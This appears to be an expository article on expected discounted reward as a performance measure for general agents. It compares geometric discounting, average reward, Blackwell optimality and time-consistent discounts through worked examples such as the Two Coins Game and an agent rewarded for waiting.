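# Expected discounted reward as a performance measure for general agents

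## How discounted reward scores an agent in one environment

Expected discounted reward measures how well a decision-maker does over time. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. The measure adds up the rewards the program can expect to receive, giving less weight to later ones. Researchers mostly use it to train programs, but some have also used it, or something close to it, in formal definitions of general intelligence that combine scores from many environments into one.

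An *agent* chooses actions, and an *environment* responds to them. In each cycle, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The record of all these signals is the *history*. Formally, an agent is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after every possible history. Researchers also call this rule a policy and write it π. An environment, written μ, is a rule of the same kind for the next observation and reward. The definitions don't restrict how either rule works inside, so π could be a neural network, a lookup table or a person pushing buttons.

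### The Two Coins Game

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives a small example called the Two Coins Game. In each cycle, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether they will show 0, 1 or 2 heads. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is 1 (a dollar) or 0.

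With fair coins, one head comes up half of the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. So an agent that always guesses 1 earns 0.5 per cycle on average, and an agent that always guesses 2 earns 0.25. The game gets harder if the coins might be biased. If each coin lands heads with probability p, a guess of 2 wins with probability p² and a guess of 1 wins with probability 2p(1−p), so 2 is the better guess once p is above 2/3. An agent that counts heads and changes its guess when the count is lopsided enough will do well with both fair and biased coins, though it may lose some early rounds before it has seen enough flips.

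Expressing the goal as a reward allows the same agent to face a coin game, a maze or chess. The agent always tries to get as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns reward. If a designer built the goal into the agent instead, the agent would have only that one goal. Explaining the goal in words requires an agent that understands language, and Legg and Hutter note that this doesn't work very well even with a dog or a cat. They use rewards, as animal trainers do. They also mention a drawback, which is that an agent that scores badly may have failed at the task or may never have worked out what the task was.

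The idea that every goal can take this form is called the reward hypothesis and comes from the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions that goals have to meet for it to hold, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) highlights what these conditions rule out. A goal has to rank any two outcomes, and it cannot forbid trading one good for any amount of another. A rule never to trade a life for any sum of money would break the second condition.

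### From rewards to a value

Suppose the coin game never ends. Total reward is then useless as a score, because an agent that earns 0.5 per cycle and an agent that earns 0.25 both have an infinite total. The standard repair is to multiply each reward by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every cycle of delay. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards, the *return* is

γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

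This is *geometric discounting*, so called because the weights form a geometric series. The return is always finite because no reward exceeds 1, so the return cannot exceed the sum of the weights, Γ = γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ). This formula follows because multiplying Γ by γ gives the same series without its first term, so Γ − γΓ = γ. At γ = 0.95, the sum is 19. Many textbooks leave the first reward undiscounted, which makes the sum 1/(1−γ). For example, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) uses a constant reward of 1 at γ = 0.9, which gives a return of 10. The two conventions always rank agents the same way.

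The return still depends on luck, since the same agent can meet good and bad runs of coins. The score therefore averages over all possible histories and weights each history by its probability. To get that probability, as Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, one goes through the history cycle by cycle and multiplies together the probability that π gives to each action and the probability that μ gives to each observation and reward. Dividing the average return by Γ gives the *value* of agent π in environment μ:

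V = (1/Γ) E(Σ γ^i r_i)

E is the average over histories, and the sum runs over all cycles i = 1, 2, 3, .... Dividing by Γ makes the value a weighted average of rewards and keeps it between 0 and 1. In the game with fair coins, counting from the first guess, the agent that always guesses 1 has a value of 0.5 for any γ, because its expected reward is the same in every cycle. γ matters when expected rewards rise or fall over time.

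The timing of a reward can greatly affect how much it adds to the return. In Legg and Hutter's example, γ is 0.95 and the reward is 0.7. Ten steps away, this reward contributes 0.7 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.42. A hundred steps away, it contributes about 0.004, roughly a hundredth as much. The table repeats the calculation for other discount factors and adds two measures of how far ahead rewards still count.

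| γ | Reward of 0.7, 10 steps away | Reward of 0.7, 100 steps away | 1/(1−γ) | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.00002 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.004 | 20 | 13.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 100 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 1,000 | 693 |

Both of the last two columns are called the *effective horizon* in different papers. Legg and Hutter use 1/(1−γ), and write that an agent with γ = 0.95 will not plan further than about 20 cycles ahead. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, calls 1/(1−γ) the quasi-horizon and uses "effective horizon" for the number of cycles after which half of the total weight remains, ln 2 / ln(1/γ), which is about 13.5 at γ = 0.95. The difference doesn't matter for most purposes. More importantly, rewards beyond either horizon still count. At γ = 0.95, about 36% of the weight lies beyond cycle 20, which is enough to change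 which of two agents scores higher.

Leike defines the horizon more carefully. The user picks a tolerance ε, and the horizon is the number of cycles after which at most a fraction ε of the weight remains. Ignoring every reward past that point changes the value by at most ε. With a tolerance of 1%, the horizon at γ = 0.95 is 90 cycles. Below, "effective horizon" means 1/(1−γ) unless otherwise stated.

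These horizons are measured in cycles, and a cycle can be any length of time. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that if each step takes a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to two seconds. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers an industrial process with one decision per hour and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. The corresponding discount factor is about 0.999998.

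### Where the formula came from

Economists were the first to use geometric discounting. In "A Note on Measurement of Utility" (1937), Paul Samuelson modelled a person who spreads income over time. The person adds up the utility (roughly, the satisfaction) of income at each future date, after shrinking it exponentially at a constant rate. This is geometric discounting in continuous time. According to Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, Samuelson mainly wanted to measure utility and used choices over time to do so.

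According to *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum, and he disavowed any connection with welfare. Economists adopted the model anyway, to describe behaviour and to evaluate public policy. Frederick and colleagues attribute this to its simplicity and its similarity to compound interest, since nobody had shown that it was empirically valid.

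The same sum also appeared in dynamic programming, a family of methods for working out the best decisions step by step. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) traces the history. Richard Bellman studied discounted reward in 1957. Ronald Howard examined the average reward per step in 1960 because the undiscounted total may be infinite, and David Blackwell addressed the same problem in 1962 by discounting. Reinforcement learning is an approximate form of dynamic programming, and discounted reward is now its most popular criterion.

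### Why discount geometrically?

The first reason textbooks usually give for discounting is that it keeps the sum of rewards finite. It does, but so do many other sequences of decreasing weights, so this is a weak argument for geometric discounting in particular. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* calls the explanation unsatisfactory because it gives no insight into what γ means and so doesn't help in choosing it.

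γ can be interpreted as the agent's chance of surviving each cycle. Suppose the agent's life ends with probability 1−γ in every cycle, whatever it does. It then survives to collect a reward i cycles ahead with probability γ^i, so its expected total undiscounted reward equals the discounted sum. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) equates a discount factor of 0.95 with a mean lifetime of 19 periods.

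I the argument depends on the death rate being constant, known and outside the agent's control.

Dewanto and Gallagher note that a single γ describes the risk of death badly when an agent's own choices can get it killed. Uncertainty about the death rate also changes the shape of the weights. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) considers a case where the death rate is constant but unknown, and the chance of surviving to time t is (β/(β+t))^α, where α and β describe the initial uncertainty. This is hyperbolic discounting. The weights fall quickly at first and then more and more slowly, because an agent that has survived a long time has evidence that its death rate is low.

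We can also interpret γ in terms of an interest rate. If money grows by a fixed percentage each cycle, a dollar now is worth more than a dollar later. Dewanto and Gallagher give the matching rate as (1−γ)/γ, or about 5.3% per cycle at γ = 0.95. This interpretation makes sense for the dollars in the Two Coins Game, but less sense for the points a chess program gets for winning, which it can't save or lend.

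Convenience probably explains most of the formula's popularity. The return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the following cycle (in the convention that leaves the next reward undiscounted), so an algorithm can improve its estimate for one moment by using its estimate for the next. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, the update is a contraction. Each full round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so dynamic programming reliably converges. Discounting also gives a higher score to an agent that reaches a reward sooner. In an example from Murphy with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17.

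Geometric discounting is also *time-consistent*, meaning that the agent will later still prefer the plan it made earlier. This is because the relative weight of two future rewards depends only on the time between them, which doesn't change as they come closer. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, credit Robert Strotz with proving that no other discounting has this property if the weights depend only on the delay.

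### Three uses of one formula

When an engineer trains an agent to maximise expected discounted reward, the discount factor γ is a setting to tune. The engineer can try 0.95, then 0.99, and keep whichever produces better behaviour, without believing that a reward a hundred steps away matters less. Convenience is a good reason for choosing a value of γ, because the engineer can check the results against the agent's intended purpose.

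An observer who scores an agent with the formula has no such check, because the score is the final judgement. γ therefore helps decide which of two agents did better. *Event-Driven Models* (2019) argues that this is a mistake, because a preference for near rewards belongs in an agent's strategy, not in a judgement of which of two lives is better. Discounting from the first moment would make the beginning of a life much more important than its end. At γ = 0.95, the first 20 cycles carry about 64% of the weight, however long the agent goes on. The objection is strong where someone added γ for convenience, but much weaker where the environment really ends with probability 1−γ in each cycle, since the agent is then more likely to live through the early cycles than the late ones.

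The formula can also supply one term in a score over many environments. The same γ then applies to all of them, even if a cycle lasts a tenth of a second in some and an hour in others, so an agent's rank may depend on a value of γ that suits few of them. Legg and Hutter's own measure, universal intelligence, bounds the total reward in each environment instead of discounting it. Does a formula that works for training an agent also work for scoring one from outside and comparing agents across many environments?

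## Two learners and a fixed discount factor

Legg and Hutter illustrate the problem of choosing γ with two imaginary agents. The first, a quick learner, soon finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. The second, an explorer, spends its first 80 cycles trying out actions, earning only 0.2 per cycle, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle for ever. After 100 cycles the quick learner has collected 90 and the explorer 36. The explorer catches up at cycle 640, and by cycle 1,000 it leads by 936 to 900.

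The quick learner's value is 0.9 at every γ, because its reward never changes. The explorer's value depends on how much weight falls after cycle 80. The first 80 cycles carry a share of 1 − γ⁸⁰ and all later cycles together carry γ⁸⁰, so its value is

0.2(1 − γ⁸⁰) + 1.0γ⁸⁰ = 0.2 + 0.8γ⁸⁰

| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Quick learner | Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
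| 0.998 | 500 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The ranking flips at γ ≈ 0.9983, where γ⁸⁰ = 0.875 and the effective horizon is about 600 cycles. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, the quick learner wins easily, even though the explorer does better in every cycle from the 81st onwards. The agents and their rewards are the same in every row of the table, so γ alone determines which agent ranks higher.

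Raising γ to 0.999 puts this explorer ahead, but the quick learner would lead again if the exploring took 134 cycles instead of 80. More generally, Legg and Hutter argue that for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. A horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They conclude that geometric discounting has only turned the problem of weighing near rewards against distant ones into a parameter, without solving it. They want a single definition of intelligence, and a free parameter gives them a range of definitions.

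This objection matters much less to someone choosing a system for a particular job. A firm that will run a system for 100 cycles should buy the quick learner, and a γ that reflects the system's expected life will rank that learner higher. But for a measure of general ability, there is no expected life from which to set γ.

### When the best-scoring agent stops learning

The two learners' behaviour was fixed in advance, but γ also affects which behaviour earns the highest score. A low γ can make it best to stop learning.

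Suppose an agent knows one option that pays 0.6 in every cycle. A second option, which it has never tried, pays 1 in every cycle with probability 0.1 and otherwise always pays 0. A single trial reveals which. If the trial succeeds, the agent earns 1 for ever. If it fails, the agent loses one cycle and goes back to 0.6. The expected value of trying is therefore

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6γ = 0.1 + 0.54γ

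This exceeds 0.6 only if γ is above about 0.926. At γ = 0.9 the trial is worth 0.586, so the best-scoring agent stays with the option it knows. It learns nothing by staying, so it faces the same choice with the same information in the next cycle and never tries the other option. In one case out of ten, the other option would have earned it 0.4 more per cycle forever.

Researchers call a choice among options with unknown payoffs a *bandit problem*. Hutter cites results from the 1980s showing that in such problems, for any γ below 1, the Bayes-optimal policy (the one with the highest expected discounted reward given the agent's beliefs) can get stuck on an inferior option. A higher γ makes this rarer but doesn't rule it out. If the untried option has a 1% chance of being good, trying it is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.993, and this threshold approaches 1 as that chance shrinks.

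We can also read the same example as a test with two environments. The untried option is good in one, with weight 0.1, and worthless in the other, with weight 0.9. At γ = 0.9, an agent with the highest possible combined score never finds out which environment it is in. This result is correct if γ stands for a real 10% chance of dying in each cycle, because the agent probably won't live long enough to benefit from finding out. But if γ is there only to keep the sum finite, the measure penalises exploration for no good reason.

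### Average reward

The main alternative to discounting is *average reward*, which is the total reward divided by the number of cycles, in the limit as the number of cycles goes to infinity, where that limit exists. The quick learner's average reward is 0.9 and the explorer's is 1.0, however long the exploring takes. In the bandit example, trying the unknown option once gives an expected average of 0.64, compared with 0.6 for never trying it. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) explains that discounting gives early cycles more weight, so initial conditions matter, while average reward weights all times equally and depends on how the agent behaves once it has settled down.

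The two criteria can disagree even when there is nothing to learn. Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, adapts an example that can be told as a story about a delivery robot. The robot can repeat a printer loop, which takes 5 steps and gives a reward of 5 at the end, or a mail loop, which takes 10 steps and gives a reward of 20. (The paper's text gives the mail reward as 10, but its later averages and threshold require 20.) These rewards exceed 1, but dividing them all by 20 would not change the ranking. The printer loop averages a reward of 1 per step, and the mail loop averages 2.

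Over 10 steps, the printer loop gives a reward of 5 at step 5 and another 5 at step 10, while the mail loop gives 20 at step 10. The mail loop has the higher discounted value if 20γ¹⁰ > 5γ⁵ + 5γ¹⁰, which simplifies to γ⁵ > 1/3. So the robot should choose the mail loop only if γ is above 3^(−1/5), or about 0.803. Below that, the printer loop has the higher discounted value, although it gives half as much reward. The threshold also depends on the length of a step. If an engineer made each step a tenth as long, the loops would take 50 and 100 steps, and the threshold would rise to about 0.978 even though the robot's job had not changed.

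### Is there anything to maximise?

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) raise a more radical objection in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. They consider *continuing tasks*, which never divide into episodes, such as managing a warehouse's stock or controlling the temperature in a data centre. An optimisation problem needs a set of candidates and a number measuring how good each one is. They argue that discounted reinforcement learning, as usually formulated, lacks such a number.

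The argument depends on the usual definition of an optimal policy, which is one whose discounted value is at least as high as every other policy's from every state. A *state* is a description of the situation complete enough that earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next. When the agent can store a separate action for each state in a table, an optimal policy exists. But most interesting problems have far too many states for a table, so engineers use *function approximation*, a compact formula, such as a neural network, that computes the action from a description of the state. The formula can't represent every policy, and it usually can't represent the optimal one. Of the policies it can represent, one may be better than another from some states and worse from others, and then the definition doesn't determine which is better overall.

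A small example shows how this happens. Suppose an environment alternates between states A and B, whatever the agent does. Action x pays 0.9 in A and nothing in B, and action y pays 1 in B and nothing in A. The best policy is obviously x in A and y in B. But suppose the agent's formula can't tell the states apart, so that it must either always do x or always do y. At γ = 0.8, the values are:

| | Always x | Always y |
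|---|---|---|
| Starting from A | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Starting from B | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Average of the two | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Always doing x is better from A, and always doing y is better from B. To choose between them, someone has to decide how much each state counts.

Naik and colleagues consider several ways to do this. One is to count only the state in which the agent starts. They reject this because it gives too much importance to the early part of the agent's life, and a long-lived agent may never see its starting state again. Another is to weight each state by the share of time the agent spends there, which is half for each state here. This gives the last row of the table, which shows the two policies' average rewards and would be the same at any γ. If the starting state is drawn in proportion to the time the agent spends in each state, the state in every later cycle has the same distribution.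 The expected reward is then equal in every cycle, so weighting the cycles differently doesn't change the result as long as the weights add up to 1. This method therefore reduces discounted reward to average reward. Naik and colleagues also mention arbitrary weights, which they consider useful in some applications but an extension of the usual framework.

The title of their paper is stronger than this argument supports. Scoring policies only from the starting state gives each one a number that can be maximised, even though the usual definition, which requires a policy to be best from every state, may not pick out a best policy when the choice is restricted. Dewanto and Gallagher write down this objective for policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters to raise its score. They note that the resulting policy may not be optimal from other starting states. *Learning to Reason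 Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also works with a restricted set of policies and a fixed start, and proves that one of three policies is optimal for every γ above some threshold. White (2017), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, makes the weights on states part of the task, through an "interest function" that specifies how much the user cares about each state.

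The remaining objection is a reasonable judgement about which objective suits a very long-lived agent. It resembles the complaint in *Event-Driven Models* that discounting makes the beginning of a life count for more than its end, but it doesn't prove that there is nothing to maximise. Some researchers have nevertheless adopted the original argument unchanged. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), a study of pricing algorithms, cites it as a reason to maximise average reward.

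The value defined earlier starts at the first cycle with no history, so it gives every agent a number and can rank any two of them. The claim that there is no optimisation problem therefore doesn't apply to it, but the complaint about early life does. If the environment above starts in A, then at γ = 0.8 the agent that always does x scores higher, although it earns less in the long run.

### Discounted training, undiscounted scores

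Researchers often train agents with one criterion and score them with another. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, point out that the great majority of benchmarks, including Atari games and the simulated robots of MuJoCo, score trained agents without discounting, while most successful algorithms maximise discounted reward during training. They changed a standard algorithm, TRPO, to maximise average reward directly, and the new version did significantly better than the original on the most difficult MuJoCo tasks. This is good evidence that training on something close to the final score helps, but it isn't evidence about whether the final score should be undiscounted.

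Dewanto and Gallagher studied how γ affects training by having agents learn to cross a 25-by-25 grid with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state. The agents settled on inferior routes when γ was low and learned slowly when it was high. The critical value was about 0.83 on this grid, but in other environments it changed with the number of states and the size of a reward. They conclude that average reward is worth using and studying further, mainly because it removes the need to tune γ.

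Discounting can reduce the random variation in an algorithm's estimates, though it adds some bias. Earlier work found that when rewards are rare, a γ below the critical value is likely to improve learning, because it reduces the errors in the estimates by more than it distorts the goal. These are good reasons to discount during training, but not when comparing the finished agents.

### Letting γ approach 1

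If a low γ favours quick rewards, moving it closer to 1 fixes this in any single environment with finitely many states and actions. A policy is *Blackwell-optimal* if it has the highest discounted value from every state for all γ between some threshold and 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every such environment has at least one Blackwell-optimal policy.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines a proof. The proof considers policies that assign one fixed action to each state. The value of such a policy solves a set of linear equations with γ in the coefficients, so it is a ratio of polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also a ratio of polynomials. Unless this difference is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many values of γ, and the ranking of the two policies can change only at those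 values. Because there are finitely many policies and states, no ranking changes above some γ below 1. A policy that is best just above that γ stays best as γ increases toward 1. The ranking of the delivery robot's two loops changes once, at γ = 0.803, and the mail loop is Blackwell-optimal.

A Blackwell-optimal policy always has the highest average reward, but a policy with the highest average reward isn't always Blackwell-optimal. In another of Schneckenreither's examples, one loop pays 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, while another pays 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. Both average 1 per step, but the first has a higher discounted reward at every γ below 1, so only the first is Blackwell-optimal. Blackwell optimality therefore seems to combine the advantages of both criteria, since it ranks policies by long-run reward and uses early rewards to break ties.

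But each environment has its own threshold, which a learning agent doesn't know. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive an upper bound on the threshold when all rewards and probabilities are fractions, though the threshold can be extremely close to 1. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, report that in the worst cases 1/(1−γ) may have to be of the order of 2^(n/3), where n is the number of states. With only 60 states, that is about a million cycles. Their results cover two-player games as well as single agents. The results require limits on the size of the rewards and the fineness of the probabilities, because the number of states alone doesn't bound the threshold away from 1.

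No fixed γ is therefore high enough for a measure that covers environments of every size. For any γ below 1, some environments have a higher threshold, and in those the highest-scoring agent isn't Blackwell-optimal. This adds a rate to Legg and Hutter's point about horizons. One could let γ approach 1 separately in each environment before adding up the scores, but where the limits exist, that replaces discounted value with average reward.

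A γ close to 1 also makes learning harder. Schneckenreither splits the return, with the first reward undiscounted, into three parts: the average reward divided by 1−γ, a fixed amount for rewards that come early or late (the *bias*), and an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1. In the example with the two loops, at γ = 0.99, the better choice has a value of 100.502 and the worse one 100.482. Almost all of each value is the average reward multiplied by 100, and the agent has to learn this shared part accurately before it can use the difference of 0.02 to choose between them. Schneckenreither's algorithm estimates the average reward separately and subtracts it.

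*Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) also shows that an agent can't always be sure which policy is better. In its example, one policy has a long-run average reward of 2 and another has 2 + θ, where θ is unknown and close to 0. The first policy earns more early on, so it is better if θ is exactly 0, but the second is better if θ is even slightly positive. Since the rewards are noisy, no amount of data can prove that θ is exactly 0. The paper gives an algorithm whose chance of recommending a wrong policy still shrinks towards zero, provided that every state can be reached from every other. But the algorithm can stop and certify its answer at a chosen level of confidence only if exactly one policy satisfies the optimality equations for average reward and bias.

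### What average reward leaves out

Average reward is also flawed, because it ignores any reward collected in a finite time. Boone and Tuynman call it "often too asymptotic". If the explorer needed a billion cycles instead of 80 to find its perfect strategy, its average reward would still be 1.0 and it would still beat the quick learner, even though the people who switched it on would not live to see the benefit. Average reward therefore errs in the opposite direction from discounting with γ = 0.99.

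The problem is worse in a task that ends. Dewanto and Gallagher consider the common model of such a task, in which the agent enters a final state and receives 0 for ever. Every policy that reaches the final state then has an average reward of 0, whether the agent won or lost. They get around this by sending the agent back to the start, so that the average covers many attempts. That makes sense for a game that people play repeatedly, but not for a task that the agent can attempt only once.

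Average reward can also jump when a policy changes only slightly, as Grand-Clément and Petrik note. Suppose an agent earns 1 per cycle until it presses a button that ends all reward. If it never presses the button, its average reward is 1. If it has a one-in-10,000 chance of pressing it in each cycle, it will almost certainly press it eventually, and its average reward is 0. With discounting at γ = 0.99, the value falls only from 1 to about 0.99. If the agent's distant future matters, discounting understates the harm of the policy change; otherwise, average reward overstates it.

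Research on average reward has grown recently despite these difficulties. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) uses it to train agents to explore, and argues that discounting is unsuitable for this. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) develops a version for tasks whose steps take different amounts of time. The theory is still less developed than that of discounting. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) attributes this to the loss of the contraction that γ provides, and existing convergence results require extra assumptions or give weaker guarantees.

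One of these assumptions matters a great deal for general agents. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) favours average reward for agents that never stop learning, but notes that researchers commonly assume something like *ergodicity*, which here means that the long-run average doesn't depend on where the agent started. Hutter objects that the real world isn't ergodic, since losing an arm is irreversible. One can still define the score without this assumption by fixing the starting point, but then a single early mistake can determine the whole score, and outside well-behaved environments the average may not converge.

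## An agent rewarded for waiting: average reward, moving windows and growing horizons

Average reward ignores anything an agent collects in a finite time, and a fixed γ favours agents that are quick. Hutter uses a small environment that shows both problems and a third, an agent that keeps changing its plan. The agent has two actions, a and b. Action a does nothing. If the agent first chooses b in cycle k, it receives a reward of (k−1)/k and no reward after that. The reward is therefore 0 in cycle 1, 1/2 in cycle 2 and 0.99 in cycle 100. Waiting always raises the reward, but an agent that never chooses b gets nothing.

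### When should the agent act?

If the agent lives for m cycles and maximises its total reward, it should wait until its last cycle to act. As m goes to infinity, that cycle moves ever further into the future, and in the limit the agent never acts, which Hutter summarises as "Immortal agents are lazy". The agent then earns nothing, although it could have earned an amount as close to 1 as it liked.

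Taking the limit in the other order doesn't help, because the average reward over an infinite lifetime is 0 for any fixed policy. An agent that collects a reward of 0.99 therefore gets the same score as one that never acts.

Another idea is to look only a few cycles ahead and to move this window along as the agent ages. Many chess programs do something like this. With a window of two cycles, an agent in cycle k compares a reward of (k−1)/k now with k/(k+1) in the next cycle. The later reward is larger, so the agent waits. It makes the same comparison in every cycle, so it waits for ever and gets no reward. A wider window has the same result, since the agent always plans to act in the window's last cycle. Lattimore and Hutter use this environment, with the numbering shifted by one cycle, as an example of the worst case for such an agent. They add that game-playing programs rarely seem to have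 this problem, presumably because most games don't reward waiting in this way.

Geometric discounting does make the agent act. Acting in cycle k contributes γ^k(k−1)/k to the return, and this is at least as good as acting one cycle later if

(k−1)/k ≥ γk/(k+1), which simplifies to k² ≥ 1/(1−γ).

The agent should act in the first cycle that satisfies this, so it waits for roughly the square root of its effective horizon. At γ = 0.9 it acts in cycle 4. At γ = 0.99, cycles 10 and 11 are equally good. As γ approaches 1, the wait grows without bound, so in the limit the agent never acts. No policy is best for all γ close to 1. Blackwell's theorem guarantees such a policy only when there are finitely many states, and here the offer is different in every cycle.

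Finally, suppose the reward in cycle k has the weight 1/(k(k+1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. Hutter calls this *quadratic discounting*. The weighted reward is 1/12 for acting in cycle 2, 1/18 in cycle 3, and less after that, so the agent acts in cycle 2.

| Criterion | Acts in cycle | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward over m cycles | m | (m−1)/m |
| The same, as m goes to infinity | never | 0 |
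| Moving window of two cycles | never | 0 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 10 or 11 | 0.90 or 0.91 |
| Quadratic | 2 | 0.50 |

Under quadratic discounting, the agent's horizon grows with its age, so it is still short in cycle 2. This is why the last row may seem at odds with Hutter's recommendation of quadratic discounting for making agents far-sighted.

### Which agents keep to their plans?

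The agent with the moving window always has a sensible plan and never carries it out. Lattimore and Hutter work out exactly which discounts avoid this. They let an agent use a different list of weights at every age, and write d(k, t) for the weight that an agent of age k puts on the reward in cycle t. The agent is *time-consistent* if, in every environment and after every history, its current weights recommend the same action as its earlier weights did. Their theorem is that this happens exactly when the weights at each age are a multiple of the original ones:

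d(k, t) = c_k · d(1, t) for every t from k onwards,

where c_k is a positive number that may depend on the age k but not on t.

An agent is time-consistent if its weights change only by a common positive factor as it ages, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which plan scores higher. This condition is also necessary. If the ratio between the weights of two future cycles changes as the agent ages, we can build an environment in which it abandons its plan. The agent has a single choice, between a reward in the earlier cycle and a reward in the later one, and the rewards are set so that the young agent is indifferent. Since the ratio has changed, the older agent strictly prefers one of them. If we make that reward very slightly smaller, the young agent will plan to take the other, but the older agent will still prefer this one and abandon the plan. A time-consistent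 agent must therefore keep every such ratio fixed, which means that its weights can change only by a common factor.

The moving window breaks this rule. At age 1 the agent gives cycle 2 a weight of 1 and cycle 3 a weight of 0, but at age 2 it gives both a weight of 1.

Strotz's result follows from the theorem. Suppose the weights depend only on the delay, so that a reward n cycles away always has the weight f(n). At age 1, the agent gives cycles 2, 3 and 4 the weights f(1), f(2) and f(3). At age 2, it gives the same cycles the weights f(0), f(1) and f(2). By the theorem, one list must be a multiple of the other, so each f(n+1) is the same fraction γ of f(n), which is geometric discounting.

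The best-known discount that fails the test is *hyperbolic discounting*, with weights 1/(1 + κ × delay), where a larger κ means more impatience. Economists use it to describe how people choose. Lattimore and Hutter cite evidence that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. The formula gives the same pattern with κ = 1 per day. At first, the $110 has a discounted value of 3.44 and the $100 has a value of 3.23, but thirty days later the values are 55 for the $110 and 100 for the $100.

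An inconsistent discount doesn't always do harm. With κ = 0.01, a hyperbolic agent in the waiting environment plans from the start to act in cycle 11, and it does so. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that the loss from inconsistency, judged by the original weights, is at most about the sum of the changes in the weights from one age to the next. Small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in a geometric discount, therefore do little harm.

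An agent that knows it will change its mind can also plan around this. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each age as a separate player in a game. They prove that the game always has an equilibrium, a plan that no player could improve on by changing only its own move. The two-cycle window has two equilibria. In one, the agent is willing to act in even cycles, so it acts in cycle 2 and earns 1/2. In the other, it is willing to act in odd cycles, so it acts in cycle 3 and earns 2/3. The theory doesn't determine which one the players should choose, and Lattimore and Hutter take this as a further reason to use time-consistent weights.

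Equilibria can also be very hard to find. In *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023) study agents that discount geometrically but change γ as they age. They prove that deciding whether an equilibrium can begin with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so it takes exponential time in the worst case, whereas finding the best policy for a fixed γ takes only polynomial time. Their example also shows that raising γ every year to make an agent more far-sighted can make it abandon its plans. An agent chooses between a reward of 100 and a reward of 110 one cycle later. It prefers 110 when γ is 0.95 and 100 when γ is 0.75. If γ changes from either value to the other before the choice, the agent drops its plan.

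### Horizons that grow with age

The theorem still leaves a lot of freedom, because any list of weights is time-consistent if the agent adopts it at the beginning of its life and keeps it. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (Ko and Huh, 2026) describes this freedom using two properties. The first is that discounting can be done in stages, so the weight from now to next week times the weight from next week to next month equals the weight from now to next month. The second is that the weight depends only on the delay. Under mild conditions, only geometric discounting has both properties. Quadratic discounting has the first, which makes it time-consistent, but not the second.

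Giving up the second property allows the horizon to grow. "Horizon" here means the number of cycles after which half of the remaining weight is left. Quadratic discounting gives cycle k a weight of 1/(k(k+1)). This equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so when the weights from cycle k onwards are added, the later terms cancel and the sum is 1/k. From cycle 2k onwards the sum is 1/(2k), which is half as much, so an agent of age k has a horizon of k cycles. Hutter gives the horizon for several discounts, and the table adds an example for an agent of age 100.

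| Discount | Weight of cycle k | Horizon at age k | Example at age 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed life of m cycles | 1 up to m, then 0 | (m−k+1)/2 | about 450 (m = 1,000) |
| Geometric | γ^k | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) | 13.5 (γ = 0.95) |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k+1)) | k | 100 |
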